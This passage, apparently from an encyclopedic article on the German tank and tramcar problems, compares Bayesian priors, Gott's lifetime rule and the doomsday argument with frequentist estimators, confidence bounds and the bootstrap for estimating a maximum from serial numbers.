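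Other priors for two unknowns are not conjugate. Asai's 2023 paper combines a Pareto prior for the width with a uniform prior for the lower end, and the posterior for the width is no longer Pareto. An exam question from the University of Cambridge's *Foundations of Data Science* course describes the range by its midpoint and half-width. When the midpoint is known, the half-width has a Pareto posterior, and the largest distance from the midpoint replaces m. When the midpoint is also unknown and has a bell-curve prior, students only have to give an unnormalised posterior density and a program that draws weighted random samples from it.

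## What the choice of prior changes

With four captured tanks, the 95 per cent bound ranges from 99 to 148 across the three Pareto priors. With only one observation, the prior matters far more, and one prior that looks harmless gives no answer.

### A flat prior after one sighting

Suppose that Newman's traveller, having seen tram 100, treats every whole-number total as equally probable beforehand. The likelihood of a total N is 1/N for any N of 100 or more, so with a flat prior the posterior is also proportional to 1/N. To turn these weights into probabilities, he has to divide each of them by their sum,

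1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + …

and the sum is infinite. The hundred terms from 1/100 to 1/199 add up to more than a half, because each is larger than 1/200. The two hundred terms from 1/200 to 1/399 also add up to more than a half, and so does every later block that ends at double the number where it began. As Höhle and Held point out, a flat prior therefore gives no proper posterior after one observation. Totals up to a million have a finite weight and totals above a million have an infinite one. The same holds for any other number the traveller might propose as a bound.

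A cap on N makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends largely on the cap. If the traveller assumes that no town has more than L trams, the posterior median is close to √(mL), where m is the largest value seen. With m = 100, a cap of 10,000 gives a median of about 1,000, and a cap of a million gives about 10,000. A traveller who sets a high cap to be safe will therefore get a much higher estimate.

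### Jeffreys's solution

Jeffreys gave each total a prior weight of 1/N instead. Multiplying by the likelihood, which is also 1/N, makes the posterior proportional to 1/N², and these weights have a finite sum. The probability that the total exceeds some number x is the sum of the weights above x divided by the sum of all the weights from m upwards. Robert and colleagues give it as

P(N > x) = [1/(x+1)² + 1/(x+2)² + …] / [1/m² + 1/(m+1)² + …] ≈ m/x.

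The approximation works because the sum of 1/r² from any large number upwards is close to 1 divided by that number. Setting m/x to one half gives a posterior median of about 2m. The traveller who has seen tram 100 should therefore assign a 50 per cent chance to the town having more than 200 trams, a 10 per cent chance to more than 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance to more than 2,000.

For tram 100, the exact sums give a median of 199, so the approximation is very close. It is poor for tram 3, where the exact probability of more than six trams is 39 per cent rather than 50, and the exact median is 5.

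The posterior mean is infinite, because multiplying each N by its weight of 1/N² gives the sum of 1/N again. This also weakens the usual case for the median, because the expected absolute error is infinite for every estimate. Robert and colleagues note that Jeffreys did not justify using the median. The traveller can still use the median as the point where an even bet is fair. Robert and colleagues add that people often cite the tramcar problem as an argument for Bayesian methods over maximum likelihood, which would put the total at 100.

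### The argument from units

On a continuous scale, the case for the 1/θ prior depends on what happens when the units change. The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted priors to be as objective as any other part of a statistical analysis. His *Prior Probabilities* (1968) starts from the rule, which he thought nobody could dispute, that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities.

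Take the buses that leave a stop every θ minutes. One passenger measures in minutes and another in seconds, and neither knows anything about the timetable. Let the first passenger's prior density be f(θ). Anyone can convert it to seconds, which stretches the scale by 60 and divides the density by 60. But the second passenger is just as ignorant as the first, so by Jaynes's rule the converted density must be the same function f. The same must hold for any change of units, so for every positive number a,

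f(θ) = a × f(aθ).

Setting θ to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/θ. Jaynes works through a similar case in which two observers, whose watches run at different speeds, estimate the rate of a random event. The resulting prior gives equal weight to any two ranges whose ends are in the same ratio. For the time between buses, the range from 5 to 10 minutes has the same weight as the range from 50 to 100 minutes.

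This argument has a gap. Multiplying a prior with infinite total weight by a constant doesn't change the posterior, so the passengers could require only that their densities be proportional. Every power of θ passes that weaker test, including the flat prior. An earlier argument from Jeffreys, which Jaynes also reports, closes the gap. The 1/θ prior keeps its form when θ is replaced by a power of θ, but the flat prior doesn't. For example, a flat prior for the side of a square is not flat for its area, whereas a prior of 1/side becomes a prior of 1/area. Jaynes thought this was a step in the right direction, but it covers only powers, and he preferred to ask which changes leave the problem unchanged.

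Neither argument strictly applies to trams, because a count has no units to change. The 1/N prior is the whole-number counterpart of 1/θ, and the case for it is that large counts behave much like continuous quantities.

In his textbook *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) presents the taxicab version as folklore that statisticians had passed on by word of mouth. It dates back to at least 1942, when, according to Simon, Alan Turing and the mathematician Andrew Gleason discussed it in a Washington restaurant. In Jaynes's version, a passenger wakes on a night train that has stopped in an unknown town, and all he can see is a taxi numbered 27. Jaynes says that almost everyone is drawn to the estimate 54, though few can explain why. The 1/θ prior provides an explanation, because it makes 54 the posterior median.

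### Objections to improper priors

The 1/N prior is itself improper, since its weights sum to infinity. Taken literally, it means the traveller would have to be certain, before seeing any tram, that the town has more than a million, because the totals up to a million have finite weight and the larger totals have infinite weight. Yet after seeing tram 100, he gives that only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

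According to Robert and colleagues, Jeffreys thought it convenient to let certainty have the value infinity instead of 1 when a quantity has an infinite range. They reply that calculations which divide by infinity have no meaning. In a 1931 book, Jeffreys had dealt with the difficulty differently, remarking that very small and very large values do seem to be excluded in practice. For hypothesis tests, however, he required the prior for the quantity under test to have a finite total, because an improper prior leaves the comparison between hypotheses undefined.

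Jaynes accepted an infinite set only as the limit of finite ones. In his example, the probability that a whole number is even can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how the set of whole numbers is built up. Applied to the taxicab problem, his policy means putting a cap on N, calculating the posterior and then raising the cap. If the posterior settles down as the cap rises, the improper prior can safely stand in for a very high cap. After one observation, the posterior settles down with the 1/N prior but not with the flat prior.

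A different objection is that nobody is as ignorant as the prior implies. Newman's traveller has never heard of the town, but he has seen other towns. Jaynes replied that rejecting complete ignorance because it does not exist would be like rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. This defends the prior as a starting point for theory, but it gives the traveller no reason to ignore what he knows about towns.

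### Locomotive 60 under different priors

In *Think Bayes, Second Edition*, Downey (2020) tries several priors on Mosteller's single sighting of locomotive 60. With a flat prior capped at 500, 1,000 or 2,000, the posterior mean is 207, 333 or 552 respectively. The table also gives medians and 95 per cent bounds, and the corresponding results for the 1/N prior.

| Prior | Cap | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
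|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 500 | 173 | 207 | 450 |
| Flat | 1,000 | 244 | 333 | 869 |
| Flat | 2,000 | 345 | 552 | 1,678 |
| 1/N | 500 | 106 | 144 | 365 |
| 1/N | 1,000 | 112 | 179 | 559 |
| 1/N | 2,000 | 116 | 216 | 760 |
| 1/N | none | 119 | infinite | 1,190 |

Under the flat prior, each doubling of the cap multiplies the median by about 1.4 and almost doubles the bound. Under the 1/N prior, the median hardly changes and approaches 119 as the cap rises, but the mean increases by nearly 40 with each doubling and has no limit.

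Under the 1/N prior, the 95 per cent bound slowly approaches its uncapped value of 1,190 as the cap rises. With a cap of 2,000, it is still only 760. The choice of cap matters little for a central estimate from one sighting, but anyone who wants an upper bound has to decide how large a railway could really be.

When the answer depends this much on the prior, Downey suggests collecting more data or finding out more about railways. If you also see locomotives 30 and 90, the flat prior with the same three caps gives means of 152, 164 and 171, and the 1/N prior gives 131, 133 and 134. The means under the 1/N prior now barely depend on the cap, but those under the flat prior still rise with it, and Downey concludes that three locomotives are not enough to make them converge. Without any cap, the mean would be about 179 under the flat prior and 134 under the 1/N prior.

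Downey supports the 1/N prior with background information on company sizes. Most industries have many small firms and a few very large ones, and he cites a power law that the economist Robert Axtell found in data on American firms. But Axtell's law describes the share of firms above a given size, which falls roughly as 1/N, so the share with exactly N locomotives falls roughly as 1/N². With a 1/N² prior, seeing locomotive 60 gives a median of 84 and a 95 per cent bound of 266, far below the figures for 1/N.

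How you came to see the locomotive can account for the difference between a 1/N² prior and a 1/N prior. If you are equally likely to meet any locomotive in the country, you are ten times as likely to meet one from a fleet of 500 as one from a fleet of 50. Multiplying the 1/N² prior by N to allow for this brings it back to 1/N. If you instead pick a railway at random and then look at one of its locomotives, the prior stays at 1/N².

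### Several observations under a flat prior

With two or more observations, a flat prior over all the whole numbers does give a posterior, and it has a simple formula. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n items from N. Each set of n tanks has probability 1/C(N, n), so the posterior is proportional to 1/C(N, n) for any N of at least m. Höhle and Held find the sum of these weights with hypergeometric functions. A shorter route uses an identity that holds when n is at least 2:

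1/C(N, n) = n/(n−1) × [1/C(N−1, n−1) − 1/C(N, n−1)].

Add up the right-hand side for N = x+1, x+2 and so on. The term subtracted at each step cancels the term added at the next, and only the very first term survives. The total weight above x is therefore

n/(n−1) × 1/C(x, n−1).

Setting x to m − 1 gives the weight of all the possible totals. Dividing the weight above x by this gives

P(N > x) = C(m−1, n−1) / C(x, n−1)

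for any x of at least m − 1. For the four tanks, C(59, 3) is 32,509, so the probability of more than x tanks is 32,509/C(x, 3). This is 50.1 per cent for 74 tanks and 48.1 per cent for 75, which puts the median at about 74.5. It first drops below 5 per cent at 159 tanks, the 95 per cent bound. The formula also gives the 5 per cent probability, found earlier, that N is exactly 60.

Höhle and Held also give the posterior mean,

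(n−1)(m−1) / (n−2)

which is 88.5 for the tanks. From their formula for the variance, the standard deviation is 50, so the posterior is wide even after four captures.

| Prior for the four tanks | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/θ, continuous scale | 71.4 | 80 | 127 |
| Flat, no cap | about 74.5 | 88.5 | 159 |
| Flat, capped at 100 | 70 | 73 | 95 |

The medians differ by less than five tanks, but the highest bound is 64 tanks above the lowest. The median depends mostly on totals not far above 60, where the likelihood is high and the priors are similar. The bound depends on the upper tail, where the captures provide little evidence, so the prior has more influence.

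The flat prior corresponds to K = −1 in the Pareto scheme, because a Pareto density is proportional to 1/θ^(K+1), which is then constant. No real Pareto distribution has a negative K, but the updating rule still works, and after n observations the posterior has shape n − 1. On the continuous scale, the probability that θ exceeds x is then (m/x)^(n−1), and the whole-number formula approaches this when m and x are large. For the tanks, the continuous version gives a median of 75.6, a mean of 90 and a bound of 163.

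Since K acts like a number of earlier observations, a flat prior counts as minus one observation. An analyst who starts with a flat prior and captures four tanks gets the same continuous posterior as one who starts with 1/θ and captures three with the same highest number. The flat prior therefore favours larger fleets than 1/θ does, by an amount that one capture offsets, although it is often described as adding no information to the data.

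An analyst can use the same reasoning to work out how many observations are needed for a proper posterior with a finite mean and variance. The posterior is proper if its shape parameter is above 0, its mean is finite if the shape is above 1, and its variance is finite if the shape is above 2.

| Finite quantity | Observations needed with 1/N | Observations needed with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
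| Median and bounds | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Variance | 3 | 4 |

With two observations and a flat prior, Höhle and Held's median is 2(m − 1). If an army has captured two tanks and the higher serial number is 60, the median is 118. The 1/N prior gives almost the same median, 119, after a single sighting of number 60.

A cap makes all these quantities finite from the first observation. But a quantity depends heavily on the cap when the analyst has fewer observations than the table lists for it. The means for locomotive 60 depend on it this way under both priors.

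### Proper and informative priors

Simon recommends checking how the answer changes with the prior, and does so for the first three captures from his simulated fleet of 20 tanks. The analyst is sure that the enemy has no more than 35 tanks. A flat prior up to that cap gives a posterior median of 19, and raising the cap to 60 or 70 moves the median only to 20.

Simon then supposes that the army would change its strategy if the enemy had more than 30 tanks. The probability of this is 6.6 per cent with the cap at 35, 18 per cent with the cap at 70, and 21 per cent with no cap. Raising or removing the cap therefore roughly triples the probability on which the decision depends, although it has little effect on the median.

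Background information is often vague, and someone has to translate it into numbers. Jaynes calls information testable if there is a definite way to check whether a proposed prior agrees with it. His example of untestable information is a report that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that θ might exceed 100. Even someone who greatly respects Jones's judgement could not turn that report into a distribution.

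Höhle and Held make such a translation for the Munster Bank, an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. A historian wanted to know how many accounts its head office in Cork had held. The surviving records list 48 customers with unclaimed dividends, and their highest account number is 1,812. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is 1,850 and the 95 per cent bound is 1,929. Höhle and Held then imagine a former employee who recalls about 2,000 accounts. They express this recollection as a negative binomial distribution, a bell-like curve over the whole numbers, with a mean of 2,000 and a 95 per cent probability of being 2,500 or less.

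With 48 observations, this prior moves the posterior mean by only about one account, from 1,850.4 to 1,851.7, so the historian didn't need the interview to estimate the number of accounts. The prior also raises the standard deviation from 35 to 40, even though it contains more information than the flat prior. The employee's figure lies above almost all of the flat prior's posterior, so this prior gives more weight to the upper tail.

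Downey generally prefers informative priors. In his view, choosing a model is already subjective, so a neutral-looking prior does not make the analysis objective. Background information is worth using when data are scarce, though the prior hardly matters once data are plentiful. When lives depend on the answer, he sees no merit in "pretending to know less than you do". Jaynes would agree that an analyst should use all the relevant information, but he wanted rules that lead everyone with the same information to the same prior. There is no such rule for converting an officer's view of the enemy's factories into a distribution for the number of tanks. The practical course is to calculate the bound under several priors that informed people might hold and report the range.

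### Forecasting how long something will last

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule in *Nature* for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. The rule treats the age as a single observation from a range between zero and the unknown total lifetime. Gott had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, then eight years old.

If there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, the fraction of the Wall's lifetime that had already passed was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 95 per cent probability, it lay between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent. If 97.5 per cent had passed, the time remaining was 1/39 of the age, and if only 2.5 per cent had passed, it was 39 times the age. The 95 per cent interval for the future is therefore

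age/39 to 39 × age

which for the Wall was about two and a half months to 312 years. The 50 per cent interval runs from a third of the age to three times the age, or from 2.7 to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

The 1/θ prior gives the same interval. After one observation m, the probability that θ exceeds x is m/x. Setting this to 97.5 and 2.5 per cent puts the total between m/0.975 and 40m, and subtracting the age leaves m/39 and 39m. The blog post *What you know when you know nothing* describes a similar puzzle, in which a traveller has been rafting across a body of water in thick fog for ten minutes and has no idea how wide it is. By Gott's rule, the rest of the crossing will take between 15 seconds and six and a half hours.

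The physicist Carlton Caves objected in 2000 that people almost always know something about the time scale involved. He drew up a list of dogs and offered to bet that the oldest ones would not live to twice their current age. Gott's rule makes that an even bet for every dog, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would expect a puppy to double its age easily and a 14-year-old dog not to. A dog's age is useful only when combined with a prior that has a scale of about a dozen years, and the 1/θ prior has no scale.

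Defenders reply that the rule is meant only for cases where the age is the only information, which is not true of a dog. This is mathematically fair, since an observer with a better prior should use it, but it leaves the rule with few applications. Even a visitor to the Berlin Wall in 1969 knew something about how long regimes and fortified borders had lasted elsewhere. The upper end of Gott's interval is also 1,521 times the lower end, so a correct forecast is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

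The likelihood raises a separate difficulty, because the probability that a tourist arriving on a random date finds a wall standing is proportional to the wall's lifetime, θ. This adds a factor of θ, which cancels the 1/θ in the likelihood. The age then rules out lifetimes shorter than itself but leaves the relative probabilities of longer ones unchanged. Gott's interval still follows if the prior for the lifetimes of walls falls as 1/θ², but generally not with other priors. In the same way, a 1/N² prior for railways becomes 1/N for somebody who meets a random locomotive.

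### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the roughly 108 billion human births so far. With the 1/N prior, the median for the total number of humans who will ever live is 216 billion. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 108 billion births would take about 800 years. The 95 per cent interval for future births runs from 2.8 billion to 4.2 trillion, which would take about 20 to about 32,000 years at that rate.

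Downey's exercise uses a simpler prior, in which a civilisation is equally likely to be short-lived, with 200 billion people in all, or long-lived, with 2,000 billion. Under uniform sampling, any particular birth number up to 200 billion is ten times as probable in the short-lived civilisation, so the posterior probability of a short life is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Downey calls the prior dubious. If long-lived civilisations were ten times as probable to begin with, the same calculation would give 50 per cent.

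The answer also depends on whether one counts births or years. Gott applied his rule to the age of the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years, and obtained a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. The median is another 200,000 years, compared with 800 years when counting births. The two calculations disagree because births have become far more frequent, so a person cannot be a random draw from the species' births and also live at a random moment in its history.

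Some philosophers reject the argument on the same grounds as the objection about the wall. They hold that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, so anyone who exists should first multiply the prior for each N by N. In Downey's example, this makes the long-lived civilisation ten times as probable beforehand, and the birth number then brings the odds back to even. This principle, called the self-indication assumption, is awkward too, because it raises the probability of theories with enormous populations so much that a philosopher could be almost certain of one without looking at any astronomical evidence.

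## Frequentist estimators and how they compare

Unlike Bayesian estimates, frequentist estimates of the number of tanks don't depend on a prior. Frequentists judge an estimator by how it performs over repeated samples from the same fleet, whatever the fleet's size. In the taxicab problem, that performance depends on how the largest number varies from sample to sample.

### The distribution of the largest value

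The largest of n values is no more than x only if all n of them are. On the continuous scale, each value has probability x/θ of being no more than x, and the values are independent, so

P(max ≤ x) = (x/θ)ⁿ

for any x between 0 and θ. With θ = 80 and four captures, the largest number has a 1 in 16 chance of being 40 or less and a 34 per cent chance of being above 72.

Differentiating this formula gives the density of the largest value, n·x^(n−1)/θⁿ. Multiplying the density by x and integrating from 0 to θ gives the mean:

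nθ / (n+1).

The bias of an estimator is its average error. The largest value, m, has a bias of −θ/(n+1) as an estimate of θ. With four captures and θ = 80, m averages 64, which is 16 too low.

For whole numbers, the average largest number can be derived without calculus. The n captured tanks leave n + 1 gaps in the series: one below the lowest, one above the highest and the rest in between. The N − n uncaptured tanks fill these gaps, and by symmetry each gap has the same average size, (N − n)/(n + 1). Subtracting the average top gap from N gives the average largest number, n(N + 1)/(n + 1), which is 64.8 when four tanks are captured from a fleet of 80. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) gets the same result by multiplying each possible largest number by its probability and adding the products.

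### Removing the bias

Since m averages n/(n+1) of θ, multiplying it by (n+1)/n removes the bias. The unbiased estimator on the continuous scale is therefore

(n+1)m / n

which is 75 for the four tanks. For whole numbers, Clark and colleagues solve the formula for the mean for N and put the observed m in place of its average. This gives

m(1 + 1/n) − 1

which is 74.

The whole-number estimator is the largest number seen plus the average gap. The four gaps below number 60 average 14, and the gap above it has the same expected size, so the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74. If the army had captured the whole fleet, there would be no gaps and the estimate would be exactly N. For the traveller who has seen only tram 100, the estimate is 199, the same as the exact posterior median under Jeffreys's prior. For Goodman's office furniture, it is 2,876, nine short of the true total.

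Clark and colleagues also derive an estimator for a series whose first number is unknown. If s is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers seen, the estimated total is

s(1 + 2/(n−1)) − 1.

The 2 accounts for numbers that may be missing at both ends. A visitor who sees taxis 1019, 1040, 1042 and 1060 would estimate a fleet of about 67.

### Why no other unbiased estimator is more precise

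Twice the sample mean is also an unbiased estimator, because uniform values average θ/2. For the tanks it gives 80.5. But it depends on the lower numbers, which contain no information about θ once m is known. It can even be smaller than the largest number seen. If the captured numbers were 5, 10, 12 and 60, the estimate would be 43.5, which is impossible because there is a tank numbered 60.

A method by the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell improves such an estimator by replacing each estimate with its average over all samples that have the same m. If the largest of four numbers is 60, the other three are uniform between 0 and 60 and average 30. The sample mean then averages (60 + 3 × 30)/4, or 37.5, so twice the sample mean averages 75. This averaging leaves the estimator's mean unchanged but removes the variation that comes from the lower numbers. Any unbiased estimator that uses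 the lower numbers can therefore be replaced by a function of m alone with a smaller variance.

Only one function of m is an unbiased estimator of θ. If there were two, their difference, h(m), would average zero for every θ, so the integral of h(x)·x^(n−1) from 0 to θ would also be zero for every θ. That is possible only if h is zero throughout. So (n+1)m/n has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators. Höhle and Held credit Goodman with the corresponding result for whole numbers, published in 1952.

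### Mean squared error

An unbiased estimator can still be far from the truth in most samples. The mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias, measures the typical size of the errors. For an estimator that multiplies m by a constant r, the mean squared error in units of θ² is

r²·n/(n+2) − 2r·n/(n+1) + 1.

Setting r to 1 gives 2/((n+1)(n+2)) for m itself, and setting it to (n+1)/n gives 1/(n(n+2)) for the unbiased estimator. The expression is quadratic in r and has its minimum, 1/(n+1)², at r = (n+2)/(n+1). The best constant multiple of m is therefore (n+2)m/(n+1), which Kiefer found by minimizing the worst-case error.

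The table gives the estimates for the four tanks on the continuous scale, with the bias in units of θ and the variance and mean squared error in units of θ².

| Estimator | Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value, m | 60 | −0.200 | 0.0267 | 0.0667 |
| Posterior median, 1/θ prior | 71.4 | −0.049 | 0.0377 | 0.0401 |
| Best multiple, (n+2)m/(n+1) | 72 | −0.040 | 0.0384 | 0.0400 |
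| Jackknife | 73.5 | −0.050 | 0.0517 | 0.0542 |
| Unbiased, (n+1)m/n | 75 (74 in whole numbers) | 0 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| Posterior median, flat prior | 75.6 | 0.008 | 0.0423 | 0.0424 |
| Posterior mean, 1/θ prior | 80 | 0.067 | 0.0474 | 0.0519 |
| Twice the sample mean | 80.5 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | 90 | 0.200 | 0.0600 | 0.1000 |

The jackknife is a general method that estimates bias by leaving out each observation in turn. Here it adds (n−1)/n of the gap between the two largest values to m. Rumsey's *Uniform Estimation* lists it as unbiased, but it has a small bias of −θ/(n(n+1)). Its variance is higher than that of the unbiased estimator because it depends on the second-largest value as well as on m.

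Twice the sample mean has a larger mean squared error than m, even though m is always too low. The differences among the better estimators are small. With four observations, the unbiased estimator's mean squared error is about 4 per cent higher than that of the best multiple of m. Rumsey simulated 100,000 samples of 20 values with θ = 1 and found mean squared errors of 0.00227 for the unbiased estimator and 0.00226 for the best multiple, compared with 0.00432 for m and 0.01664 for twice the mean.

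After a single sighting, m and 2m have the same mean squared error, θ²/3. Doubling m removes the bias but quadruples the variance, and these effects cancel exactly. Multiplying m by 1.5 reduces the error to θ²/4, so by this criterion the traveller who sees tram 100 should guess 150.

Other criteria favour other multiples. Suppose an estimate is useful to the army only if it is within 10 per cent of the truth. Rumsey found numerically that the best multiplier for a tolerance of δ is 1 + δ, regardless of the sample size, and the formula for the distribution of m confirms this. Raising the multiplier as far as 1 + δ can only help, because no estimate can yet exceed the truth by more than a proportion δ, but raising it further reduces the probability of success. The army should therefore multiply 60 by 1.1 and guess 66. This rule is within 10 per cent of the truth in 55 per cent of samples of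 four, compared with 33 per cent for the unbiased estimator.

### The best multiple as a Bayes estimate

The best multiple is also a Bayes estimate, under the 1/θ prior and the loss that Kiefer used, the squared fractional error. Under the posterior, the mean of 1/θ is n/((n+1)m) and the mean of 1/θ² is n/((n+2)m²). The expected loss of the estimate r·m is therefore

1 − 2r·n/(n+1) + r²·n/(n+2)

which is the formula for the mean squared error again. It has the same minimum, 1/(n+1)², at the same multiple of m.

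In the frequentist calculation θ is fixed and m varies, while in the Bayesian one m is fixed and θ varies. Both depend only on the ratio m/θ, which has the same distribution in each. *Constructing and extending n = 1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (2026) states the general rule. Suppose a set of transformations, such as changes of unit, leaves a problem and its loss function unchanged. Under certain conditions, the best estimator that respects those transformations is then the Bayes estimator for the right Haar prior, which the transformations determine. For changes of unit, that prior is 1/θ.

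### The upper confidence bound

The probability that m/θ is no more than u is uⁿ, whatever θ is. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot, because it lets them turn a statement about the data into one about the unknown. Setting uⁿ equal to α, the accepted risk of being wrong, gives u = α^(1/n). The ratio m/θ exceeds this value with probability 1 − α, and rearranging the inequality gives

θ < m·α^(−1/n).

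*Using the Uniform Distribution in Teaching the Foundations of Statistics* (Rohde, 2007) presents the result as a confidence interval from m to m/α^(1/n). For the four tanks, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is 127.

The credible bound under the 1/θ prior is the same number, because its formula is also m·α^(−1/n).

The two bounds have different guarantees. If θ is 80, the 95 per cent confidence bound is too low only when all four captured numbers are below 37.8, which happens in 5 per cent of samples. The failure rate is the same whatever θ is, so the general can rely on the rule without any prior belief about how many tanks the enemy has. But only the credible bound gives a probability that this particular enemy has fewer than 127 tanks, and using that probability requires accepting the prior.

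If the maximum θ were 120, the largest of four captured numbers would be 60 or less in (60/120)⁴, or 6.25 per cent, of samples. Under the 1/θ prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 120 is also 6.25 per cent. The first figure is a frequency over samples and the second is a degree of belief about θ, but they are equal for every possible maximum.

Marchand and Strawderman (2006), in *On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals for some restricted parameter space problems*, prove that the right Haar prior gives this kind of agreement for a wide class of pivots. The most familiar case is the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is also unknown. As *Objective Priors* (2011) explains, a prior proportional to 1/σ then gives credible intervals with exactly the stated coverage, the same intervals that introductory textbooks derive from Student's t distribution. In other problems,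 which Wasserman (2011) discusses in *Frasian Inference*, posterior probabilities and confidence levels differ enormously.

With whole numbers, the agreement is only approximate. Goodman's confidence bound, which Höhle and Held reproduce, is the largest N that gives a probability of at least α that the largest number seen is m or less. For the four tanks, the bound is 125.

### How other priors separate the bounds

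A flat prior gives a 95 per cent credible bound of 163 on the continuous scale, well above the confidence bound. Over repeated samples of four tanks, this credible bound is too low in only 1.8 per cent of samples. With two tanks, it is too low in one sample in 400. A general who uses it is less likely to underestimate the enemy than the 95 per cent label suggests, but will prepare for a larger force than necessary. The two bounds almost agree when there is more data. For the Munster Bank's 48 account numbers, the confidence bound is 1,926 and the flat-prior bound is 1,929.

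An informative prior can lower the bound, but how often the bound is high enough then depends on θ. For the officer whose aerial photograph led to a prior with b = 50 and K = 2, the 95 per cent bound after four captures is 1.65 times the larger of m and 50, so it is never below 82. If θ is less than 82, the bound is always high enough. If θ is larger, the bound is too low in 13.6 per cent of samples, compared with the stated risk of 5 per cent.

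The officer's prior gives a 37 per cent probability that θ is above 82, and 13.6 per cent of 37 per cent is 5 per cent. The bound would therefore hold 95 per cent of the time over many enemies whose fleets varied as the prior describes. A frequentist wants a 95 per cent success rate for each value of θ, so that the bound remains reliable even if the officer has misjudged the enemy.

### Why the error shrinks like 1/n

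The square root of the mean squared error is a typical error in the same units as θ. It is close to θ/(n+1) for the unbiased estimator based on the maximum, and θ/√(3n) for twice the sample mean. With 100 observations, these are about 1 per cent and 6 per cent of θ. Twice the sample mean would need about 3,400 observations to be as precise as the estimator based on the maximum is with 100.

An average is wrong because values that are too high and values that are too low do not cancel exactly. The sum of n independent deviations typically grows like √n, and dividing by n leaves an error proportional to 1/√n. The error in m has a different source, the empty stretch between m and θ. A strip of width w just below θ contains nw/θ observations on average, so a strip several times as wide as θ/n is unlikely to be empty. More precisely, the probability that m falls short of θ by more than tθ/n is

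(1 − t/n)ⁿ

which approaches e^(−t) as n grows. The shortfall therefore follows an exponential curve instead of a bell curve, as Rohde notes.

The fast rate depends on the uniform density dropping abruptly from 1/θ to zero at θ. If the density fell linearly to zero at θ instead, far fewer observations would fall near θ, and the shortfall would shrink only like 1/√n.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

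The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates an estimator's error without a formula. The analyst treats the sample as the whole population, draws n values from it at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. The analyst then uses the spread of the new estimates around the original one to estimate how far the original tends to fall from the true value. This works for averages and many other statistics, but not for a maximum.

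A resample reproduces m whenever it includes the largest observation. This happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which is 68 per cent for four tanks and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as n grows. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, credits the example to Bickel and Freedman, who published it in 1981. Most resamples therefore suggest that the maximum has no error at all, whereas in real samples on the continuous scale m never equals θ. Collecting more data does not help, because the 63 per cent is a limit as n grows.

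For the tanks, the largest number in a resample is 60 with probability 68 per cent, 42 with probability 25 per cent, 40 with probability 6 per cent and 19 in the few remaining cases. An analyst who took the 95th percentile of these values as an upper bound would get 60 again.

One remedy is to draw fewer values than the sample contains. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion*, trace this method to Bickel and colleagues in 1992. If an analyst draws 100 values at a time from a sample of 10,000, only about 1 per cent of the resamples include the largest observation. *moonboot* (2024), which describes an R package of such methods, uses the maximum of a uniform sample as a test case. Horowitz describes a related method, subsampling, which draws the smaller samples without replacement, so that each is itself a random sample from the original population. Neither method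 helps much with a sample of four tanks, because the smaller samples could contain at most three values.

An analyst who trusts the uniform assumption can use the parametric bootstrap, which draws new samples from a fitted distribution, in this case the uniform distribution from 0 to 60. The ratio of each new maximum to 60 has exactly the same distribution as m/θ. This ratio is below 0.473 in 5 per cent of the new samples, and dividing 60 by 0.473 gives 127, the same confidence bound as before.

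### The dispute over criteria

*Pathologies of Orthodox Statistics* (Minka, 2001) argues that unbiasedness and maximum likelihood are rules of thumb that sometimes violate common sense. In its first example, someone decides in advance to flip a coin 12 times and gets three heads, so the unbiased estimate of the probability of heads is 3/12. If the person had instead decided to flip until the third head, and this took 12 flips, the unbiased estimate would be 2/11. The flips and the likelihood are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of samples that could have occurred but did not.

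The same thing can happen with tanks. Suppose the army had decided to stop at the first number above 50, and it captured 19, 40, 42 and 60 in that order. The likelihood is still 1/θ⁴ for any θ of at least 60, so the posterior does not change. But the rule (n+1)m/n is no longer unbiased, and with θ = 80 it would average about 103. An unbiased rule for this plan is 2m − 50, which gives 70 for this sample, while (n+1)m/n gives 75. A frequentist would reply that the analyst needs to know the plan because it affects how often a rule goes wrong. The 95 per cent confidence bound also depends on the plan, and with θ = 80 it would hold in about 99 per cent of samples.

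Minka also objects that unbiased estimates depend on the scale used for the parameter. The unbiased estimate of θ² for the tanks is 5,400, whose square root is 73.5, and the unbiased estimate of 1/θ is 1/80. The estimate of θ could therefore be 73.5, 75 or 80, depending on whether the analyst chooses an unbiased estimate of θ², θ or 1/θ. Posterior means also depend on the scale, but posterior medians and upper bounds do not.

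He objects to maximum likelihood because it approximates Bayes' rule only when the prior is flat and the likelihood has a sharp peak. In one of his examples, an analyst has two measurements of each of many objects, all with the same unknown error variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that variance approaches half the true value as the number of objects grows. The failure is less serious in the taxicab problem, because m approaches θ as the sample grows. A problem more like the taxicab one involves a uniform distribution from θ to 2θ, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is half the largest value. Rohde reports that, in large samples, a weighted average of this estimate and the smallest value has less than half the mean squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate alone.

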